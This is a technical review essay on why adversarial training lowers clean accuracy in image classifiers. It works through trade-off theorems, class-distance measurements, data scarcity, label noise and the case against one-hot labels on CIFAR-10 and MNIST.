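At this scale the clean-accuracy drop on CIFAR-10 is small. The leader's 93.68% is 1.10 points below the normally trained WRN-28-10 on RobustBench and 2.32 points below Bunzel's reference for that architecture, though neither of those networks used 300 million extra images. The natural-robust gap is still 19.97 points. Closing most of it by scale alone looks impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy near 90% would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. Even then a gap of up to ten points would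 remain, which they attribute to attacked images that people also misclassify.

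## Why does adversarial training lower clean accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 are on average 7.59 points less accurate on clean pictures than normally trained networks of the same or a related architecture, according to Bunzel. Since the architectures are so similar, the cause must lie in the training or in the task itself. The oldest explanation is that the task makes this drop unavoidable, because no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Later work argues that such classifiers do exist for photographs but that adversarial training fails to find them, either because it has too few pictures or because it doesn't learn some of the pictures it has. If the oldest explanation is right, changing the labels can't produce a classifier that is both very accurate and robust.

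### Features that an attacker can flip

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built the best-known model of an unavoidable trade-off. Each "picture" in it is a list of $d+1$ numbers, called features, and belongs to one of two equally likely classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

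The first feature matches the class with probability $p$. Tsipras and colleagues use $p = 0.95$ as their example. Every other feature is random, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $+\eta$ or $-\eta$, depending on the class.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. A classifier that uses a single weak feature is right about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the correct class 99.87% of the time. This is almost five points better than the first feature alone, and normal training will learn to use the average.

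Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06. This is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, but far too little to turn the first feature from +1 into −1. The averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

No cleverer combination of the features avoids the choice. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

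$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta ,$$

which is $19\delta$ when $p = 0.95$. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. At 95% the two accuracies can be equal.

The factor of 19 arises because attacked inputs from one class can look the same as unattacked inputs from the other. Suppose an input's first feature is +1 and its weak features centre on −0.03. If it is unattacked, it belongs to class −1 and has a misleading first feature, which happens to 5% of that class. If it has been attacked, it belongs to class +1 and has a correct first feature, like 95% of that class. The classifier has to give the same answer in both cases. Each point of clean error on such inputs allows up to 19 points of robust accuracy, so a classifier with only 1% clean error can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

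The result holds for any amount of training data and any training method. It depends on the assumptions that the robust feature is imperfect and that the attacker is strong enough to reverse all the others. The trade-off disappears when the robust feature is perfect ($p = 1$).

The model also accounts for the drop in clean accuracy but not for the gap between natural and robust accuracy. Its robust classifier is about five points less accurate on clean inputs than its normal one, which resembles the drop in real networks. But that classifier is equally accurate on clean and adversarial inputs, whereas the leading CIFAR-10 network has a gap of about 20 points.

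It is harder to establish whether photographs resemble this model. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the MNIST digits and found that the normal one gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain threshold of predictiveness. They also produced a robust classifier without adversarial training by giving an ordinary one only the more predictive pixels. Adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. These results match the model's predictions, but both the dataset and the classifiers are very simple.

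One objection to the theorem is that people recognise photographs accurately and don't notice the perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues answered that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. They added that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, today's networks may rely on brittle features for their accuracy and lose it when robust training removes those features. This claim is weaker than the theorem because it covers only current networks and leaves open whether better ones are possible. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still cites this account, alongside related work by Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute the conflict to features that predict the class well but change under small perturbations.

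### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simpler example, which uses the split of the robust error that also underlies TRADES:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the natural-robust gap of the classifier $f$. The equation holds for every classifier and dataset, so it doesn't explain the trade-off by itself. Whether lowering one term raises the other depends on how the classes are arranged.

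In the example they interfere as much as possible. Each input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Stripes of width $\epsilon$ divide the interval, and neighbouring stripes belong to opposite classes. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, there are ten stripes. Since the attacker can move any input by $\epsilon$, every input is within reach of the other class.

| Classifier | Natural error (%) | Boundary error (%) | Robust error (%) |
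|---|---|---|---|
| follows the stripes exactly | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| always answers "positive" | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The classifier with the lowest possible natural error fails on every input under attack, while the classifier with the lowest possible robust error ignores its input. TRADES approaches the first as its weight $\beta$ goes to zero and the second as $\beta$ grows without limit.

The class of every input in this example is certain, so a one-hot label is exactly the true label distribution, yet the trade-off is still severe. It arises because opposite classes lie closer together than the attacker can move. If empty spaces wider than $2\epsilon$ separated the stripes, a classifier could put its boundaries in the middle of those spaces and make neither kind of error.

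### How far apart are the classes?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes in four real datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a nine-class subset of ImageNet). For each training and test picture, they found the closest training picture of a different class. The distance between two pictures is the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

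| Dataset | Perturbation limit $\epsilon$ | Twice the limit | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

On the usual 255-step scale, any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 54 steps in some pixel value. An attacker who moves each image 8 steps towards the other closes only 16 of those 54 steps.

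Yang and colleagues left out a few pictures that appear twice with different labels. One is in SVHN, and three are in Restricted ImageNet, each labeled once as a cat and once as a dog. No classifier can be right about both copies, so wrong labels make a tiny error unavoidable.

If the classes are this far apart, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. Suppose any two pictures from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Let the classifier assign each picture to the class that contains the nearest picture. A clean picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other, so it is classified correctly. If an attacker moves it by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the answer doesn't change. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an attacked picture would be at most 8 steps from its own class and at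 least 46 from any other.

Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. The two classes overlap in the model of Tsipras and colleagues because the model's random noise has no upper limit. Their theorem also requires an attacker who can cover the whole distance between the class means. The usual perturbation limits on photographs are much smaller than that distance.

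The argument concerns every picture that a class could contain, but Yang and colleagues measured only the pictures in the datasets, a gap they acknowledge. A larger sample might include pictures of cats and dogs that are closer together, although such pairs must be rare if the 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 contain none. They also didn't measure CIFAR-100 or the full ImageNet, where many classes are more alike.

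More importantly, the proof doesn't show how to find the classifier. That classifier compares each input with every possible picture of every class, but a real learner has only the training pictures. A new photograph of a cat may be closer to some dog in the training set than to any cat in it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns more generally against inferring that a learner can find a robust classifier because one exists. The inference fails even for the family of problems in its "No Free Robustness" theorem, where a perfectly robust classifier always exists and ordinary learning reaches 100% test accuracy.

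Network size does not explain the loss of clean accuracy on these datasets. Yang and colleagues trained a WRN-40-10 with access to the CIFAR-10 test pictures, and it reached 100.00% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on them. Training this way is useless as a defence, but the result shows that a standard network can represent a function that is both accurate and robust on those pictures.

Without that access, the same type of network does well only on the pictures it was trained on. The robust accuracies below are measured against ten-step PGD. Those for training pictures are the test accuracy plus the difference between training and test accuracy that Yang and colleagues report.

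| Training method | Clean, training set (%) | Clean, test set (%) | Robust, training set (%) | Robust, test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100.00 | 93.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 99.84 | 83.51 | 93.45 | 43.51 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 98.93 | 84.46 | 91.23 | 48.58 |

On the training images, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 0.16 points, and the gap between natural and robust accuracy is 6.39 points. On the test images, the drop is 10.30 points and the gap is 40.00. Nearly all of the drop and most of the gap therefore appear only on new images. Some of this is the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described, since these networks trained for 120 epochs. Each figure comes from a single run.

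Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced the difference between training and test accuracy. With TRADES at $\beta = 6$, it raised robust test accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean test accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. With plain adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.69 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy. The effect was larger on SVHN, where TRADES at $\beta = 3$ gained more than two points of clean accuracy and eight of robust accuracy.

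### Too few training pictures

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, by Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, shows how training on attacked copies of images can lower accuracy on new images when data are scarce. This is surprising because the copies keep the class of the original, so they add correct information.

Their simplest example is a prediction task with three features, in which the correct answer is a weighted sum of the features with true weights (1, 0, 1). The learner is trained on one example, with features (0, 0, 1) and correct answer 1. Many sets of weights fit this example. Like many learning methods, the learner selects the simplest solution, here the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are (0, 0, 1). The first weight is wrong by 1 and the other two are right.

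Adding a second example, with features (1, 1, 0) and again the correct answer 1, requires the first two weights to add up to 1. The sum of squares is smallest when those two weights are equal, so the weights become (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has improved, but the second, which was right before, is now wrong by 0.5.

Whether this matters depends on how much each feature varies in the inputs that the learner will meet. If the mean square of the first feature is 1 and that of the second is 10, and the features are uncorrelated, the expected squared error is

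$$1 \times 1^2 = 1 \quad\text{before, and}\quad 1 \times 0.5^2 + 10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.75 \quad\text{after.}$$

Adding one example with a correct answer has almost tripled the error. With these true weights, the added example increases the error whenever the mean square of the second feature is more than three times that of the first. A third example that determined the remaining weight would bring the error to zero. The increase comes from having too little data and using a notion of simplicity that doesn't suit the task.

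The second illustration is closer to adversarial training. The true function is a staircase, and the learner fits a smooth curve to a few points on it. Without attacked copies, the curve is nearly straight and approximates the staircase well everywhere. Attacked copies require the curve to be flat around each training point. The smoothest curve that meets this requirement bends sharply between the steps and has large errors where there are few points.

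If this explanation is right, the drop in clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it does on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found what looks like the opposite. With very few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, and it lowered clean accuracy only as they added more images. Both findings can be right. Raghunathan and colleagues discuss a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which a weak attacker causes a drop that first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. In the same analysis, the drop never disappears if the attacker is strong enough to change the true class.

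Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a remedy, robust self-training. A normally trained network first labels a large set of unlabelled pictures, and a second network then trains robustly on those pictures and the original ones. For the linear task with unlimited unlabelled inputs, they proved that the clean error is never higher than after normal training and that the robust error equals the clean error, so both losses vanish. On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled pictures and tested with twenty steps of PGD:

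| Training method | Unlabelled pictures | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | no | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | no | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Normal self-training | yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Consistency under attack only | yes | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Robust self-training, adversarial training | yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

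With extra pictures, plain adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 4.6 points compared with normal training on the same pictures, down from 7.9 points without them. The gap between natural and robust accuracy falls from 41.5 to 33.3 points. The real improvement is probably smaller. The accuracies listed for adversarial training without extra pictures exactly match those Mądry and colleagues published for their own network, so they are unlikely to come from a new run under the same conditions.

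The network in the fifth row also had the unlabelled pictures, but it learned only to give the same answer with and without an attack, and never saw the labels that a normal network would have assigned. Its clean accuracy was 6.5 points lower than that of robust self-training with TRADES. The extra pictures improved clean accuracy only when they had labels, though machine-made labels were enough.

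In the experiments with generated images, the additional images more than halved the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only slightly narrowed the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Scarce data therefore seems to be a large part of why clean accuracy falls, but it seems to explain less of why robust accuracy stays so far below clean accuracy.

### Training pictures that the network doesn't fit

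So far every label has been correct. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) studies the effect of wrong labels. Normal training eventually fits wrong labels along with right ones. This often has little effect on test accuracy, but it has a much larger effect on robustness. If a network has memorised a photograph of a cat with the label "dog", that photograph is an adversarial example for every other cat picture that an attacker can turn into it.

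To test this, Sanyal and colleagues took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, made 4,000 noisy copies, and gave some of them the wrong label. At suitable noise levels, a network that memorised the wrong labels still made almost no errors on clean test pictures, but its error under attack rose rapidly. In the 2021 conference version, they repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with three architectures. As the share of random labels grew, the error under attack rose sharply and the clean error much more slowly.

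Adversarial training partly avoids this kind of memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set and trained one network normally and one adversarially. The normal network fitted every label. The adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of which were among those assigned at random. About 9,000 of the 60,000 training pictures received random labels, and roughly 8,100 of these labels must have been wrong, so the network still learned about seven out of eight of the wrong labels.

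CIFAR-10 and MNIST also contain real labelling errors. Sanyal and colleagues inspected the training images that their robust networks misclassified and published a selection of the mislabelled ones. Neither adversarial training nor TRADES fitted any of these wrong labels, while normal training fitted them all.

Robust training lowers clean accuracy when it leaves a network unable to recognise correctly labelled pictures that look unusual, such as a rare kind of cat. A network cannot easily distinguish these pictures from mislabelled ones, since both differ from everything else in their class, and robust training tends to leave both unlearned. Ignoring the wrong labels does no harm to clean accuracy. But the test set contains unusual cats too, and a network will misclassify them unless it has memorised similar ones from the training set.

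The evidence for this comes from two comparisons. The first used self-influence, which is how much more likely a network is to classify a training picture correctly if it has trained on that picture. Self-influence is high when the rest of the dataset offers little help. CIFAR-10 training pictures that only the normal network classified correctly had higher self-influence than their class average. In the second, Sanyal and colleagues took test pictures that the robust network got wrong and searched for a similar picture among the ten most influential misclassified training pictures. They found convincing pairs, some nearly identical, but they picked these by eye and didn't estimate how many test errors arise this way.

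Their accuracy figures suggest that the share could be large. They trained ResNet-50 networks against attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation:

| Perturbation limit in training | Clean accuracy, training set (%) | Loss against normal training (points) | Clean accuracy, test set (%) | Loss against normal training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal training) | 99.98 | – | 95.25 | – |
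| 0.25 | 97.23 | 2.75 | 92.77 | 2.48 |
| 1.0 | 86.03 | 13.95 | 81.62 | 13.63 |

If a network misclassifies unusual test images because it never learned the matching training images, the losses on the two sets should be about equal, and they are at both limits.

The networks of Yang and colleagues do not fit this pattern. After adversarial training, they had 99.84% clean accuracy on the training set, so they had learned almost all the unusual pictures, but they still lost ten points on the test set. The experiments differ in architecture, type of perturbation and probably in how far training went. Even so, a network can lose clean accuracy after learning nearly all its training pictures, so failure to learn the unusual ones cannot be the only cause.

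Sanyal and colleagues suggested that more detailed labels might help by forcing a network to learn what distinguishes the varieties within a class. They tested this on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes are grouped into broader categories. They trained one ResNet-50 on the broad categories and another on the hundred classes, then added up the second network's logits within each category so that both networks predicted the broad categories. The network trained on the finer labels had a lower error under attack at every perturbation limit they tried. But both networks had normal training, so the experiment doesn't show that finer labels would reduce the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training.

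### Pictures close to the decision boundary

Another common explanation is that adversarial training requires a more complicated decision boundary than normal training does, because the network has to classify the whole box around every training picture correctly. A more complicated boundary is more likely to be wrong about new pictures. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes this as a widely acknowledged cause of the trade-off. Researchers disagree about what to do with the training pictures nearest the boundary. Some methods give them more weight, and others attack them less.

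In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the correctly classified pictures that an attacker could push across the boundary with a perturbation smaller than 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. They then attacked these pictures at only 0.8/255, or not at all, and kept the full attack for the rest. Robust accuracy hardly changed, but clean accuracy did, and the reduced attack improved it. When they weakened the attack on the other pictures instead, robustness fell sharply.

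Some of the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training therefore brings no gain in robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues argue that full-strength attacks on these pictures give the network no learnable pattern and only complicate the decision boundary. They also partly blame the labels, because conventional adversarial training assigns the same hard label to every perturbed version of a picture, including versions close to another class. Their experiment varied only the strength of the attack, so it provides no evidence for the claim about labels. A weaker attack may help because the picture was ambiguous and its one-hot label misleading, or because the network was not good enough to classify the whole box correctly.

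### Which of these costs could better labels reduce?

Labels are irrelevant to the gap if photographs are distributed like the theoretical data in Tsipras and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues, because both results limit every possible classifier, whatever labels it learned from. The measured distances between classes make such a tradeoff unlikely to be the main problem on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255. They don't rule out a weaker explanation, in which current networks rely on brittle features that robust training removes and that better labels wouldn't make less brittle.

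Accurate soft labels would not prevent the increase in error that Raghunathan and colleagues describe either. In their three-feature example, the learner receives the exact value of the true function for the additional input. No soft label could contain more information about that input, yet adding the example still increases the error. The learner needs the function's values for more inputs. Labels help in robust self-training mainly because they make half a million otherwise unlabelled pictures useful.

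Sanyal and colleagues give labels the most direct role, but it is a limited one. A network must either memorise a mislabelled example, which makes it less robust, or get it wrong, and correcting the label removes that problem. But the clean accuracy lost in robust training is lost on unusual pictures that are already labelled correctly. More detailed labels might help with those pictures by giving a rare variety its own class. Such labels can still be one-hot, as they were in the CIFAR-100 experiment, so labels can be improved without being made softer.

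Soft labels could also help by reducing overfitting, rather than by describing the pictures more accurately. Much of both losses appears only on new pictures, so anything that reduces overfitting may shrink them. Dropout raised the robust accuracy of Yang and colleagues' TRADES network by 3.74 points with the one-hot labels unchanged. A gain of the same size from soft labels would not, by itself, show that the one-hot labels were inaccurate.

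## What is the argument against one-hot labels?

Chen and Lee argue that one-hot labels misdescribe ambiguous pictures and that networks trained on them are easier to attack as a result. The argument has four steps:

1. Some pictures show features of several classes.
2. A one-hot label misstates the true label distribution of such a picture.
3. Training with cross-entropy drives the network's output towards the label, and so towards the misstatement.
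4. The resulting decision boundary is in a worse place, and attackers can cross it more easily.

Chen and Lee have changed their claim a little. In the June 2023 version of the paper, they named one-hot labels as one of the primary reasons for the gap between natural and robust accuracy. The abstract of the November 2025 revision no longer mentions the gap, and they instead call the labels a key factor in the vulnerability of networks. Neither abstract mentions that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

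### Three kinds of ambiguity

Chen and Lee's examples show different problems with labels. Some MNIST digits look like two classes, so a reader could accept either label. The true label distribution for these digits is spread across both classes because people are unsure which is right.

Some ImageNet pictures show several objects but have only one label. A soft label only partly fixes this, because its probabilities must sum to one. If a picture shows both a dog and a ball, giving each a probability of 0.5 means "a dog or a ball" rather than "a dog and a ball".

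Other problems come from the list of classes. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and one software project listed both as "sunglasses" until a GitHub contributor proposed a correction. If annotators choose between the two at random, even a sharp photograph has a true label distribution near (0.5, 0.5), and no classifier can be right much more than half the time on such photographs. Merging the classes would solve this without soft labels.

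These examples are enough for the first two steps, which say only that such pictures exist.

### The discrepancy measure

Accuracy is too crude for Chen and Lee's purpose, since two networks can be equally accurate although one fails on ambiguous pictures and the other on easy ones. They therefore define the discrepancy of a network as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true label distribution $q$ to the network's output $p$:

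$$G = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right] = \mathbb{E}_x\left[H(q,p)\right] - \mathbb{E}_x\left[H(q,q)\right]$$

The last term doesn't depend on the network, so minimising the discrepancy is the same as minimising the cross-entropy with $q$ as the label. Ordinary training uses a one-hot label instead of $q$.

Nobody knows $q$ for a real photograph. Chen and Lee approximate it with the temperature-softened output of a normally trained teacher network, and their theorem compares two temperatures.

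### The two-class theorem

Take a picture with two possible classes and true probabilities $q_1 > q_2$. Let $p^{(t_1)}$ and $p^{(t_2)}$ be the teacher's probabilities at a lower temperature $t_1$ and a higher one $t_2$, both with the first class ahead. Chen and Lee assume that a student network reproduces its soft labels exactly. The student trained at the higher temperature then has the smaller discrepancy if every picture satisfies

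$$\frac{q_1}{q_2} \le \left|\frac{\log\left(p_2^{(t_2)}/p_2^{(t_1)}\right)}{\log\left(p_1^{(t_2)}/p_1^{(t_1)}\right)}\right| .$$

The proof compares two effects of raising the temperature. A higher temperature lowers the first probability, which increases the discrepancy in proportion to $q_1$, and raises the second probability, which reduces the discrepancy in proportion to $q_2$. The condition requires the reduction to be at least as large as the increase.

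In Chen and Lee's first example, the teacher's output is (0.999, 0.001) at temperature 1, and a higher temperature (about 1.5) turns it into (0.99, 0.01). The right-hand side is

$$\frac{\ln(0.01/0.001)}{\ln(0.999/0.99)} = \frac{2.303}{0.00905} \approx 254,$$

so the softer label is better whenever the true probability of the second class is above about 0.004. Chen and Lee regard this as an easy condition to meet.

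The second example compares temperatures 5 and 7, with outputs of (0.80, 0.20) and (0.75, 0.25). Chen and Lee give the ratio as 3.88, but their probabilities give

$$\frac{\ln(0.25/0.20)}{\ln(0.80/0.75)} = \frac{0.2231}{0.0645} \approx 3.46 .$$

The second class then needs a true probability above 0.224. This agrees with the stated threshold of 0.23, whereas a ratio of 3.88 would imply 0.205. The error therefore does not change the conclusion that high temperatures suit only very ambiguous pictures.

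In both examples, the threshold lies between the two soft labels (0.004 is between 0.001 and 0.01, and 0.224 is between 0.20 and 0.25). For a single picture, the theorem implies little more than that the label closer to the truth gives the smaller discrepancy.

### The simulation with 3% ambiguous pictures

A sharp photograph of a truck may not meet even the easy condition. Chen and Lee reply that the discrepancy is an average, so a few ambiguous pictures can outweigh many clear ones. They illustrate this with synthetic pictures, 3% of which have the true distribution $(1-\gamma, \gamma)$, while the other 97% have $(1-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

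Chen and Lee assign the outputs directly instead of training a network on these data. For every picture, the model that represents training on one-hot labels gives $(1-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, and the model that represents training on soft labels gives $(1-s, s)$, with $s = \gamma/10$. They report that the soft model always has the smaller discrepancy, and that its results get worse as $s$ increases.

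The soft model's advantage depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, the discrepancies are 0.032 for the one-hot model and 0.014 for the soft one if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, but 0.0110 and 0.0109 if it is one in a thousand. The divergence grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to a possible class approaches zero, so a sufficiently confident model can have an arbitrarily large discrepancy because of 3% of the pictures.

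The two models are equally accurate, since both choose the first class for every picture. In a version with more classes, accuracy and discrepancy are even less closely related. Chen and Lee drew the true distributions at random so that at least 97% of the pictures had a class with a probability above 0.995. The soft model had a smaller discrepancy than the one-hot model even though it misclassified 1% of the pictures.

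### Does a smaller discrepancy make a network harder to attack?

The theorem and the simulation are about calibration, that is, whether a network's probabilities are right. Neither involves a perturbed picture.

Calibration can improve without any change in robustness. Suppose a network gives (0.999, 0.001) for a picture whose true distribution is (0.9, 0.1). Dividing all its logits by 1.5 changes the output to (0.99, 0.01) and lowers the discrepancy for this picture from 0.367 to 0.144. This rescaling doesn't change any predictions, so natural and robust accuracy stay the same.

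Training on real label distributions can also improve calibration more clearly than accuracy. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) compared hard labels with the distribution of annotators' answers on three datasets of images and text. Training on the distributions reduced the divergence between the models' predictions and the annotators' answers by 32% on average, with equal or higher accuracy. The paper attributes the benefits to a more correct target rather than to regularisation.

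An accurate soft label may help the attacker on the most ambiguous pictures. If the true distribution is (0.5, 0.5), a network that learns it perfectly places the picture on the decision boundary, where the slightest perturbation can change the prediction. A one-hot label pushes the picture away from the boundary. In *Doppelgangers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov (2025) argues that some classification problems have no classifier that is robust to inputs people cannot tell apart, because the classes themselves are ambiguous. The parallel is loose because these inputs differ from ordinary adversarial examples. If accurate labels do raise robust accuracy, the gain probably comes from clear pictures near the ambiguous ones, where misplaced confidence could distort the boundary.

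The assumption that the student reproduces its labels exactly is also doubtful. No network with finite logits can reproduce a one-hot label, and the outputs of adversarially trained networks tend to stay further from one-hot than those of other networks. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2024) also blame one-hot targets, but for robust overfitting. Yet they found that robust networks tend to produce smoother and well-calibrated outputs, so some of the overconfidence that Chen and Lee want to remove may already be absent.

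### One-hot labels drawn at random

Whether cross-entropy drives a network towards a misstatement depends on how the dataset's creators chose the labels. *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels* (2025) proposes that a human label is a random draw from the picture's true label distribution. If a blurred vehicle is a truck with probability 0.9 and an automobile with probability 0.1, an annotator writes "truck" nine times out of ten. Over many similar pictures, such draws average out to a soft label, as in the example of the ambiguous cats and dogs. For any number of classes, with $Y$ as the class drawn, the expected loss is

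$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}\left[-\log p_Y\right] = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i = H(q,p),$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. A loss with this property is a proper scoring rule, a term that Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Learning*, define in the same way, by the expected loss over a randomly drawn label. The gradients agree as well, because $p_i - y_i$ averages to $p_i - q_i$ over the draws.

Randomly drawn one-hot labels are thus a noisy but unbiased substitute for soft labels. With unlimited data, normal training would produce the same probabilities with either. One-hot labels can do lasting harm in normal training only if they are not random draws or if the network memorises a limited number of them.

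The labels are not random draws if the dataset's creators combine several people's answers by majority vote. With enough voters, every vehicle like the blurred one gets the label "truck", and the loss pushes the network towards certainty no matter how much data it is trained on. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows this effect on a synthetic problem, where three methods of correcting a classifier's probabilities reduced the calibration error measured against voted labels but increased the error measured against the true distribution.

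But the winner of a large vote is the most probable class, which is also the best answer a classifier can give. Voting therefore distorts the probabilities without moving the ideal boundary, though it can still make learning less efficient. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, found in a theoretical model that methods using all the individual labels learn faster than methods using combined labels, if they can represent or learn how people choose labels.

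### Memorising a single draw

Averaging over draws doesn't help a network that memorises each picture's one label, as normally trained networks tend to do. If the blurred vehicle happens to be labelled "automobile", the network learns "automobile".

Soft labels remove the randomness of drawing a single label. When the network's output for the blurred vehicle is correct, at (0.9, 0.1), the loss with the soft label is always 0.325. With a drawn one-hot label, it is 0.105 nine times out of ten and 2.303 otherwise. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) credits Menon and colleagues with the general result that labels equal to the true distribution reduce the variance of the training loss. It adds that their analysis did not explain why this should improve accuracy.

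A result for linear regression suggests when the lower variance matters. According to *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026), a 2025 analysis showed that distillation cannot beat direct training when there are more examples than parameters, but a well-chosen teacher can help when there are fewer. Image classifiers are far more complicated, but they also usually have fewer examples than parameters.

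### Why adversarial training could make one-hot labels more harmful

Memorised labels are a more plausible link to robustness than calibration is. Sanyal and colleagues showed that when a network memorises a wrong label, any similar picture close enough to be perturbed into the mislabelled one has an adversarial example. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that fitting noisy labels guarantees this vulnerability once the sample is large enough. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves for linear models that fitting noise can harm robustness even when the true function is robust. If an ambiguous picture happens to be given an unlikely label, memorising that label has much the same effect as memorising a wrong one.

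Adversarial training could increase the damage. A normally trained network can fit an odd label by changing its output in a tiny region around the picture, but an adversarially trained one has to give that label for every perturbation the attacker is allowed to make. PGD also makes new perturbed copies of the picture at every epoch, but they all keep the same sampled label, so they add no new evidence about the class.

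Three findings give reason to doubt that this effect is large. Adversarial training leaves some wrong labels unlearned, although in Sanyal and colleagues' MNIST experiment it still learned most of them. In the experiments in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, natural label noise did less harm than uniformly random noise. Sanyal and colleagues also concluded that removing noisy labels is not enough to make a network robust.

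The attack also upsets the averaging argument itself. In plain adversarial training, PGD chooses the perturbation after the label has been drawn, and this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}\left[\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta, Y)\right] \;\ge\; \max_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}\left[L(x+\delta, Y)\right].$$

The left side is the expected loss with drawn one-hot labels, and the right side is the loss with the soft label. The two losses can have different minimisers. Suppose the true distribution is (0.9, 0.1) and the attacker can shift the first logit's lead over the second by up to 2 in either direction. The loss is then lowest when the network gives the clean picture a first-class probability of about 0.94 with the soft label, or about 0.98 with drawn labels. One-hot labels can therefore cause extra overconfidence in plain adversarial training even with unlimited data, though they don't change the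 predicted class in this example. In TRADES the label appears only in the clean term, so both kinds of label give the same expected loss as long as the attack doesn't use the label.

### Predictions for experiments

The argument makes several predictions, some of which depend on how the labels do their harm:

- Soft labels should help most on datasets with many ambiguous pictures, and within a dataset the gains should occur on or near those pictures. Chen and Lee themselves say that pictures without ambiguity need no change of label.
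- Label distributions collected from people should give higher robust accuracy than equally soft labels that ignore the picture, such as smoothed ones. Shuffling the soft labels among pictures of the same class should remove much of the benefit.
- The best temperature should be the one that brings the soft labels closest to the true distributions. Higher temperatures should reduce robust accuracy even when gradient masking is absent.
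- If memorised draws are the problem, drawing a new one-hot label for each picture at every epoch should work nearly as well as a soft label, at least with TRADES. More training pictures should also reduce the advantage of soft labels. If majority voting is the problem, more pictures with voted labels won't correct the probabilities.
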